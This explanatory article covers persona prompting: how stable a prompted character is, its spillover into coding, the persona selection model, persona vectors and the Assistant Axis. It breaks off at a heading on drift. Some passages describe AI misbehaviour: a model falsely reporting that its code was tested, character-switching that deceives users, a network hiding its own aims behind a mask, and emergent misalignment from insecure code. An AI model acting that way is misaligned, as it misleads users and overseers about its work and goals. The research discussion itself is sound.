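# Persona prompting: how stable a prompted character is, and whether it changes unrelated behaviour such as coding

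## What a persona prompt is and what the two questions ask

A persona prompt is text that tells an AI language model who it is or what it is like. "You are a senior software engineer" is a persona prompt, and so is a page-long invented biography. Companies write such prompts to give a chatbot a consistent manner. Programmers write them hoping for better code, and researchers write them to make a model stand in for a person of a certain age, sex or level of education. All of them rely on the model staying in character, and most have expectations, usually unstated, about what else the persona will change about the model's behaviour.

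The companies that make the models have given different accounts of what else a persona changes. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that a role could "significantly boost Claude's performance" on complex work such as legal analysis. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, makes a smaller claim, that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and doesn't mention accuracy. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that picking a personality changes only how the chatbot communicates. If so, someone who selects the Friendly personality and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code without the chattiness. But OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, written for developers, lists decision-making style among the things a personality helps to control, and making decisions is a large part of programming.

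### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "Mary had a little", where the most likely continuation is "lamb". Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Because each pick involves chance, the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved; at zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

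Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous body of it. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if one formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model continue the Assistant's part. One early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations, all showing a helpful Assistant, before the user's question.

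Developers now also train the model on many such dialogues, a stage called post-training. They reinforce replies that are helpful and accurate and discourage those that are false or harmful. The result is the default assistant, the character users talk to when nobody has assigned another.

A persona prompt is added after all this training is over. Whoever deploys a chatbot usually places a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, and the persona normally goes there. Anthropic's example for a coding product is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." Users can also assign a persona in their own messages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, built their experiments from real conversation logs in which people asked for an answer from a persona such as a cardiologist or a data scientist.

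Either way, the persona is just more text at the front of the input. It alters no number inside the network. It does alter the probabilities of every token that follows, since the model computes each of them with the persona in view, and nothing in the mechanism confines that influence to the tokens the prompt's author had in mind. The habits from post-training are meanwhile still in the network, so any answer reflects both. (One theory, that models have learned to simulate many characters and that a prompt helps to select one, predicts quite wide effects.)

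### Kinds of persona

Researchers use the word "persona" for texts that have little in common. The simplest kind only names a role. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts such as "You are a lawyer" with 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Other personas also claim expertise. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) told models that they were experts in a subject, at three levels of specificity (history, ancient history, Minoan civilisation).

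Other personas describe temperament. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes one meant to produce an extrovert: "You are a very friendly and outgoing person who loves to be around others." Commercial personas tend to mix description with instructions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) prints the system prompt for ChatGPT's former Nerdy personality, which describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and tells the model to undercut pretension through playful language.

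A demographic persona can be as short as one word. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) added "male", "female", "elderly" or "Asian" before "assistant" in the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". The demographic personas in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) cover race, sexuality, social class, gender, religion and education.

Naming a well-known person or fictional character differs from other persona prompts because the model can draw on whatever its training text contained about them. A bare first name doesn't have this effect, which is why Luz de Araujo and colleagues used "Your name is Gustavo" as a prompt that should give the model no useful information.

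The most detailed persona prompts are biographies. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) uses biographies of several paragraphs each for two engineers, Maya and Ron, and a research librarian, Linnea, covering their careers, preferences and minor inner tensions. It argues that a model given a label may just react to a keyword, whereas a model given a whole person has to infer how that person would behave. The argument has some merit, but a longer text also has more room for stray hints. In Ron's biography, his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so a model that writes short code as Ron may only be following that hint.

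Personality descriptions have the same problem. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) used personality types from a theory of career choice, in a brief form ("realistic person") and in a longer form taken from the theory's original literature. The longer text for the artistic type describes such people as weak in clerical and business skills, so a model given that text is arguably following its instructions if it does badly on a business question.

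So a finding about one kind of persona is weak evidence about another, and reviews suggest that researchers have not been careful about the differences. Luz de Araujo and colleagues examined 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. The personas included a medical doctor, a devil's advocate and, for a coin-flipping task, a coin. Most of the papers did not systematically separate task-relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that researchers used substantially different wording to tell the model to adopt a persona and to signal a demographic group.

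### Personas for the model and descriptions of the user

In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the literature on personas into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, and personalisation, where the persona belongs to the user and the model should adapt to it. A model prompted with "You are a nurse" should answer as a nurse, whereas one prompted with "The user is a nurse" should remain the default assistant and give an answer that suits a nurse.

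The wording of a prompt does not always show whether it gives the model a persona or describes the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used model-written user profiles of 100 to 150 words, each beginning "I am...". Four of the papers reviewed in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* also used "I am...", but as the opening of a text for the model to continue, so the persona was the model's. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt separately, using "You are a lawyer" for the model's persona and "You are talking to a lawyer" for the user's. The questions below concern personas given to the model.

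### Stability and spillover

The first question is whether an assigned character is stable, both across separate conversations and within a long one. Suppose a company's system prompt tells its chatbot to act as a sarcastic friend, and a thousand users open with the same question. Most get sarcasm, but some may get an off-character answer from the polite default assistant, only because replies are sampled at random. If one user then keeps talking for two hours, the sarcasm may fade turn by turn until it is gone, which is called persona drift.

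These failures are independent. A character could be nearly perfect across a thousand opening answers and still fade by the fiftieth exchange, or it could slip occasionally from the start without getting worse. To detect either failure, a researcher needs a measure of persona fidelity, meaning how closely an answer matches the assigned character. When the whole persona is two words long, it is not always obvious what counts as a match.

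The second question is whether the persona causes spillover, meaning changes in behaviour that the prompt never mentions. For example, if a model is told that it is a mathematics expert, doing better at mathematics is the intended effect, but becoming less willing to admit mistakes is spillover.

In an invented example, the system prompt reads: "You are Edda. You have kept a lighthouse for forty years. You are blunt and dislike fuss." A user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and asks whether the function has been tested. Blunt sentences around the code would be unsurprising, since the prompt describes Edda as blunt.

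A change of style would be a function that returns the right number every time but has one-letter variable names and no comments, even though the prompt contains no instructions about code. A colleague who has to maintain the function would notice the difference.

Willingness here means only whether the answer attempts the task, and doesn't imply any inner reluctance. It would change if, for example, the model answered "I keep a light. Ask a programmer," and wrote no function.

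When a persona changes the model's competence, the model makes a full attempt at the task but gets it wrong. The median of an even number of values, for example, is the average of the middle two. Under the persona, the model might write a function that returns just one of them, even though it would have written a correct function without the persona.

The last possibility is a change in values. The function is correct, but the answer states that it passed tests when none were run. An automatic check of the code would still give this answer full marks.

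Style, willingness, competence and values can change together, and a single score doesn't show which of them changed. Suppose Edda gives ten answers and each is run against ten tests. If two answers contain no code and the other eight pass every test, the average score is 80 per cent. The average is also 80 per cent if all ten contain code and each fails two tests. In the first case, the prompt needs a sentence telling the model to write code whatever its character. In the second, it needs a different persona, or none.

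This problem arose in a study by Salomon and colleagues, who gave any answer without code a score of zero, the same as a program that fails every test. An in-character refusal therefore lowered their measure of correctness. They excluded as missing six blank answers in which the model had reached its length limit before returning any text. An answer may therefore lack code because the model refused in character or reached its length limit, rather than because it couldn't program.

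Researchers can separate the cases by counting the answers that contain no code and scoring only the rest. This can bias the score, because if the model declines mostly on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are easier and the persona looks better than it is. Researchers can also repeat the request with an explicit instruction to write the code. If the score recovers, the model still had the ability to write it.

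### The with-and-without experiment

In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a model the same tasks with and without the persona, keeps the model, settings and grading fixed, samples repeatedly and compares the results. Without the no-persona condition, the researcher can rank personas against each other but cannot tell whether any of them is better than no persona. Several of the 21 papers that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed lacked this condition.

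Studies differ in what they use as the condition without a persona. Zheng and colleagues sent only the question, while Salomon and colleagues used a neutral system prompt. The economics experiments used "You are a helpful assistant", which is itself a persona and appears in the title of Zheng and colleagues' paper as something to test.

The tasks need the same care, because a request can still imply a role after the role's name is removed. Ji and colleagues rewrote each real request into two versions, one with a persona and one without, that matched in content, length and constraints. They discarded requests that still hinted at a role or made no sense without one. In one pair, a request for example code to detect and predict sepsis, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". They wrote their grading checklists for knowledge and procedure from the version without a persona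 and applied them to both answers, so that an answer could not earn marks on those checklists merely for sounding like a data scientist. They scored reliability, knowledge, usefulness of the output and style separately, and used a program to check whether answers followed explicit instructions, such as including a fixed closing phrase.

Two answers to an identical prompt already differ, so a difference between prompts is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than this ordinary variation, which repeated sampling measures. Salomon and colleagues took five answers for every combination of four prompts, twelve tasks and two models, 480 in all. Five answers are enough to show a strong tendency but will usually miss something that happens in one answer out of fifty. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero and took one repeatable answer to each of 21,575 questions.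 This is a reasonable way to compare accuracy, but it cannot measure how much a character varies from sample to sample.

Any extra text might have had the same effect, since a long biography lengthens the input and changes its tone, whoever it describes. The usual remedy is a control persona of equal length whose content is unrelated to the task, which was the librarian's original purpose. If the engineer and librarian personas had all changed the code in the same way, the engineers' background in engineering would not have explained the change. However, a control persona is still an identity and can have effects of its own. Equal-length text that describes nobody, such as a passage about the weather, would be a cleaner test of length alone.

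Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas that should make no difference: twelve first names and six favourite colours. They measured robustness by the worst result among these personas. The lowest of a dozen scores tends to fall somewhat below the baseline by chance, so only a large gap is worrying.

Long conversations are harder to compare. Ji and colleagues extended each pair to between three and five turns, with a second model playing the user under the same instructions in both conditions. At the first turn, the two conversations differ only in the persona. After that, the simulated user is replying to different answers, so a gap at the fifth turn reflects the earlier exchanges as well as the persona. Giving both conditions the same prewritten conversation would remove the difference in earlier turns, but the model would have to continue from answers it never gave.

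## Why a persona could affect behaviour it does not mention

The invented prompt about Edda the lighthouse keeper does not mention Python. If it still changes the Python code the model writes, something the model learned in training must link lighthouse keepers to code. The best-known account of such links is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues described in February 2026. They do not claim to have originated the idea, which other writers had been discussing since 2022. They wrote mainly about default assistants, but the theory applies to persona prompts with little change.

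### The persona selection model

The theory starts from what a network must learn to predict text well. People wrote most of that text, and what a person writes next depends on what they know and want. In an example from Marks et al., Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it. By predicting many such documents, a base model learns to imitate a wide range of real and fictional characters.

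Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, produced the same effect in a small experiment. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling who wrote each one. When the network then wrote its own articles, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and the rest only with an O author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles,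 it produced A propositions 89 per cent of the time.

The experiment shows why prediction alone would teach a network to infer who is writing and continue the text as that person would. Real documents are not lists of propositions, though, and Andreas notes that real models infer a document's author much less cleanly.

On this theory, post-training narrows down what the Assistant character is like. A base model that continues a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" has many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training it on an input and a reply gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the reply and less to those that predict the opposite. Marks and colleagues therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names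 for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, and the model apparently learned the period along with the names.

Training narrows the range of Assistants a model might play, and the text of each conversation narrows it further. A persona prompt is part of that text, so it gives the model more evidence about who is speaking. Another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite comes close to showing that a persona can affect behaviour the prompt does not mention. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing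 so. The instruction gave only the name, and the model inferred the language from what it had learned about the character.

A persona prompt usually leaves much about the character undecided. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator that can run many characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the reveal several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects that all fit those answers. Similarly, "You are a ship's cook" doesn't specify whether the cook is patient or can program, and the model may settle such details only as it writes.

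Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) applied the same separation between a model and its character to modern assistants. One contributor to the discussion of *the void* advises against having the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because that description does not fully define the character.

### Spillover as a mixture of characters

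If a prompt leaves several characters possible, the chance of any behaviour is an average over them:

P(behaviour | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(behaviour | c), summed over the characters c

P(c | prompt) is the weight the prompt gives to a character c, and P(behaviour | c) is how often that character would show the behaviour. *R²A* (2026), a paper on fitting personas to tasks, writes a model's behaviour in the same form and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It adds that this describes the model's behaviour, and that the network need not have a separate part for each factor.

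Suppose a system prompt tells a model it is a ship's cook, and a user asks for a Python function. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Character | Weight | Declines to write code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant with only a cook's tone | 0.7 | 1% | 0.7% |
| A cook who cannot program | 0.2 | 90% | 18% |
| The default assistant | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |

The model declines about 19 per cent of the time, and nearly all of those refusals come from a character with a fifth of the weight. A developer who tries the prompt once will probably see working code and conclude that the persona is harmless. The same weights also affect the persona's stability, because one answer in ten comes from the default assistant and shows no trace of the cook.

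The calculation also suggests a remedy. If the prompt added that the cook learned to program at night school, the weight on the cook who cannot program might fall from 0.2 to 0.02. If that difference went to the assistant with a cook's tone, the model would decline about 3 per cent of the time.

If the model declines the first request in a conversation, the speaker is almost certainly the cook who cannot program, and the chance of declining a second request rises to about 86 per cent. If it writes the first function, that cook's weight drops to about 2 per cent and the chance of declining the second request drops to about 3 per cent. Refusals should therefore cluster in certain conversations. A model with a flat 19 per cent chance of declining each request would not produce that pattern, though a model that merely tends to repeat itself would produce some of it.

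### What a character tries and what the network can do

Marks and colleagues distinguish what a character would try to do from what the network can carry out. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. They compare well-known language model failures, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", to the second case. The theory predicts human-like intentions, but the network's capabilities limit how well it can act on them.

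It should therefore be easier for a persona to lower a model's competence than to raise it. A model that can write a correct median function can also portray someone who gets it wrong. An expert persona can only draw out ability that the model has but doesn't normally use, so it won't help with a problem the model can't solve. Marks and colleagues note that base models can write good code but often don't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training has made good code the normal answer, so an expert persona has less unused ability to draw out.

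A persona can also conflict with what the model has learned about the Assistant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model has two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one as someone who says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and the other as someone knowledgeable. If they are right, a prompt that describes a cook who has never touched a computer and then asks for careful Python might get either a muddled answer or a refusal.

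### Rival explanations

A persona prompt could also change behaviour without the model simulating anybody. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model may treat "You are a ship's cook" as an instruction to sound like one. OpenAI says that a ChatGPT personality changes only how the chatbot communicates, which fits this account. In that case, a model prompted this way would write the same function as the default assistant, perhaps with a joke in the comments, and would almost never refuse the task. Adding an instruction to return plain code without comments should remove any remaining difference.

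The effect may instead come from particular words in the prompt. "Ship" and "cook" make related words more likely, regardless of whom they describe. If that is all that happens, a prompt that describes the user as a ship's cook should change the code about as much as one that gives the model that role. Describing the same job without obvious nautical or kitchen words should change the code much less.

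*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists two similar hypotheses about training a model to show a trait. The model may learn only a surface style, such as warmth or hedging, or it may learn simple features such as tone, format and characteristic words. Other traits would then seem to change wherever their graders reward the same surface features. The same could happen with a prompt, for example if a grader marked a blunt answer as less honest only because honest answers often include hedges.

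Another explanation is that the persona conflicts with a habit of doing what users ask, which post-training has repeatedly rewarded. One line about a cook may be too weak to overcome that habit, while a page about a cook who hates computers may be strong enough. Many answers would be compromises, with the cook grumbling and then writing the function. Such answers also fit the persona selection model, since some cooks grumble and can program, so reading them won't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing models might distinguish them. If the habit explanation is right, a persona should have less effect on willingness to help in models with more helpfulness training.

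It's also possible that the model changes character depending on the task. It would chat as the cook, write code as the default assistant, and then return to the cook. The code would match code written without a persona, even if the model played the cook convincingly in the chat.

Marks and colleagues show how training could produce such switching. In their example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be true, so the system would deceive users even though neither character is dishonest. A researcher who understood both characters perfectly would still need to know what triggers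 the switch.

### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

These switches raise the question of how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without committing to one. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask only while that serves them. At the other extreme, the network runs the simulation like an operating system, and any goals belong only to the character. A looser version of this view allows for small additions, such as a filter that removes sexual content from whatever the characters produce.

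The "router" view lies between them. It holds that post-training creates a fairly simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that the choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged could switch characters until one held the user's attention, though everything it wrote would still sound like some character.

On the operating-system view, someone writing a persona prompt needs little more than a good understanding of the character to predict the model's behaviour. On the router view, they also need to know what makes the model change character. On the shoggoth view, good behaviour in character gives little assurance about unusual situations, where the network might drop the character altogether.

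Marks and colleagues offer some evidence against the shoggoth. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. We might expect an agent with its own goals to show them outside the chat format too, but the researchers usually see no sign of any. This is stronger evidence against a shoggoth that is always active than against one that would act only in rare circumstances.

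They also consider an actor, a human-like character who plays the Assistant. A persona prompt might create a similar arrangement, with the default assistant playing the cook. A faithful actor would portray the cook's ignorance of programming, while an unfaithful one might let the cook write excellent Python to help the user.

Researchers disagree about whether there is an assistant underneath the persona. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses Lindsey's argument that the Assistant is a role much like any other, such as John F. Kennedy, and considers whether post-training gives it a different status. The philosophical paper *Fictionalism about Personas* compares three views of what a model does when it takes on a persona. The model might have the persona's mental states, simulate the persona, or generate a fictional character. The paper defends the third view and argues that it explains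 the same data as the other two. If so, experiments on prompts are unlikely to show which view is right.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's preferences influence text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. They wrote a user message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. Tails meant writing a program to calculate how much poison to put in a city's water supply for maximum harm, one of those it least prefers. The message stopped just before the user gave the result, and the model had to continue it.

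Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. To check that this was not due to the wording of one message or a bias towards the word "heads", Marks and colleagues built 50 versions of the message from five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each outcome about half of the probability.

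So post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's. On the operating-system view, this would be what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which training that strengthened the Assistant's traits also strengthened them in all of the model's writing, or in every character it plays. On the shoggoth view, the network itself may have acquired the preferences. A third possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the result helps much in deciding among these explanations.

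If leakage extends to prompted personas, a ship's cook will share some of the default assistant's habits. Post-training would then change each character's behaviour as well as its weight in the mixture. The cook who cannot program might decline 40 per cent of the time instead of 90, lowering the overall rate from 19 per cent to about 9. Leakage would also make harmful characters milder than their descriptions. However, applying leakage to prompted personas is an extrapolation, because the coin-flip messages assigned no persona. A more direct test would give the model a character with different tastes, such as one who hates probability puzzles, and check whether the flip results matched the character's preferences or the Assistant's.

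### Whether the theory could be wrong

The theory implies that the materials for the Assistant exist before post-training, and several studies support this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that track character traits, form early in pre-training and still work on the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction that measures closeness to the default assistant, and Marks and colleagues report that base models have it too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a classifier can detect emotional content in a base model's internal activity as well as in its post-trained counterpart's.

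These findings fit the persona selection model, but they would also fit most theories in which post-training reuses what the model has already learned, including the word-association account. Marks and colleagues also point out that the findings may be biased, because the features that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers tend to find the reused ones.

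*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained only on third-person stories about human characters produced assistants that took on traits from the characters they resembled. The stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. If traits can pass between characters because of a resemblance, then updating a set of hypotheses about the Assistant is not the whole mechanism.

A more basic objection is that the theory can explain any result once the result is known. One reader raised this in the online discussion of Marks and colleagues' post, using the example of emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. According to the theory, this happens because people who slip security holes into code are often malicious. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning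 programmers who don't know better. If the fine-tuned models had stayed good-natured, the theory could have explained that just as easily.

Marks's side answered that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that lets anyone read or change a file. The theory also requires only that malice increase relative to the original model, and malice remains rare even after the fine-tuning. The reader conceded that the bird-name experiment would be harder to explain the other way round. That seems right, but it doesn't meet the reader's main request for surprising predictions made in advance.

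The objection is stronger for persona prompts. The theory can explain a ship's cook who declines to write code, since the model may have selected a cook who cannot program, but it can equally explain one who complies, since the model may have selected an assistant with a cook's tone. With suitable weights, the three characters in the table can reproduce any refusal rate from 1 to 90 per cent. Without limits on what counts as a character, the formula is only a rule of probability that no experiment could contradict. The theory is testable only because it also holds that the characters resemble those in the training text, and that the same few of them account for many different behaviours.

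To test it, a researcher would have to estimate the weights from one kind of behaviour and use them to predict another. They might ask the prompted cook about schooling, hobbies and computers in a few hundred fresh conversations, and count how often the answers describe someone who could program. They could use that count to predict how often the cook would refuse to write code, before asking it for any. They could also predict beforehand that refusals would cluster within conversations.

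*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a related test, which is to see how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can work out by questioning its base model. Forecasts have so far had limited success. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict how training one trait would change others, and giving it a specific theory did not clearly improve its predictions. They call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive", partly because the side effects depended on whether they prompted or trained a trait, and on how they trained it.

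## How a persona is represented inside the network

Questioning a model tests the persona selection model only through the answers it gives. With an open model, whose files anyone can download, researchers can also read the numbers the network computes while it plays a character, and change them to see the effect. The open models they have used are mostly smaller and weaker than today's leading systems.

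### Activations and directions

A network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each of the network's dozens of layers adds to these numbers, and the result after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. A persona prompt changes the activations of every token after it, because each layer also uses what the network computed for earlier tokens, including those in the prompt.

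We can think of a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that certain directions in this space stand for properties of the text. The further a point lies along one of these directions, the more strongly the network represents that property at that moment. If character traits have directions too, a researcher could measure how sarcastic a reply will be before the model writes it.

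### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors* (Chen et al., Anthropic, July 2025) describes an automatic way to find the direction for a character trait. The experiments used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information).

The method needs only a description of the trait. From this, another language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and forty questions that might bring the trait out. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the method to ten personality traits, using half of the questions to find each vector and the other half to test it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers then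 average the activations for each set of answers and subtract:

v = (mean activations in answers that show the trait) − (mean activations in answers that suppress it)

The result, v, is the persona vector. Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so the subtraction should cancel much of what they share, such as their topics.

To monitor a trait, researchers project the current activations, h, onto the vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector, α, to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

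projection = (h · v) / |v|

steering: h ← h + αv

Here h · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |v| is the vector's length. In an invented network with only two activations, the activations might average (4, 5) for blunt answers and (1, 1) for tactful ones. The vector for bluntness is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A state of (2, 1) has a projection of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. Adding the vector once moves the state to (5, 5) and raises the projection to 7.

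Steering tests whether a direction influences a trait or only tracks it. Feng and colleagues found that adding the "careless" vector once raised a model's average carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 on a 100-point scale. Adding the "self-interested" vector twice raised that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to the model's safety training. Average effects also hide a lot of variation between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector had a strong effect on some inputs but no effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

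To test the projection for monitoring, Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection before the model began its answer. The projection predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar test with five prompts at each of five levels of a trait. The projection rose roughly in line with the prompted level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination.

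This test is fairly easy, since a vector can do well on it by distinguishing a prompt that demands cruelty from one that forbids it. Measurements made before the answer are also limited, because the activations at that point depend only on the input. They are the same each time a user sends the same message to the same prompted model. These activations might indicate how often a model prompted to be a sarcastic friend will be polite instead, but not which sampled answers will be polite.

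*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found usable persona vectors in the model OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The earliest vectors could still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity with the final versions was about 0.3 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). A vector that steers successfully is therefore not necessarily the only direction that would, or the best one.

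### What steering costs

Steering can also damage a model's general ability. Chen and colleagues subtracted the vectors for bad traits from models that had acquired those traits in fine-tuning. This weakened the traits but also made the models less capable. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning instead, which reduced the pressure to learn the traits, caused little or no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

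The loss varies greatly. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), steering towards different moral outlooks lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 3 percentage points. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports much larger losses from steering with individual features of the network. Steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards a motivational manner cut its accuracy to 36.3 per cent, and steering it towards an educational manner left it at 62 per cent.

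These losses are a poor guide to how much a persona prompt harms performance. *Mind the Performance Gap* also tested prompting for the same manners, and concluded that most of the damage came from how steering alters activations rather than from the manners themselves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with prompting on eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and no steering method did better than prompting overall.

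### The Assistant Axis

A persona such as a ship's cook combines several traits, so a vector for one trait captures only part of it. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for 275 whole characters, including gamer, oracle and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that did not express the role. To get the role vectors, the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, with separate averages for answers that fully adopted the role and answers in which the model still identified as an AI.

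They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. In all three models, characters such as the bohemian, bard and ghost lay towards one end of the first direction, and the analyst, evaluator and reviewer towards the other.

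To find where the default assistant lies, Lu and colleagues collected its answers to the same questions, with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". It was almost at the end of the first direction, about 3 per cent of the range from the edge, next to the analysts and reviewers. On the next nine directions it was nearer the middle. They defined the Assistant Axis with another subtraction:

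Assistant Axis = (mean activations of the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

This definition would separate the assistant from the average role in any model. Its similarity to the first principal component is more informative, because Lu and colleagues computed that component from the roles alone. The two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, so Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction.

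Steering along the axis changes how fully a model takes on a role. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Steered further, it played a coder who prayed to "the god of the code". "Engineer" was one of the five roles nearest the assistant end of Gemma's first component, which suggests that "You are a senior software engineer" mostly describes a character the model already resembles. An ordinary professional persona may therefore move a model very little.

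Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They ran the base version of Gemma on the answers that the post-trained version had generated in each role, and the first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Some of that similarity must come from the identical text. Their steering test is better evidence because the base models generated their own text. They applied the axis from post-trained models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which then completed sentences such as "My job is to". With steering towards the assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from the pre-training text, with post-training adding associations such as being an AI.

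### Drift by type of conversation

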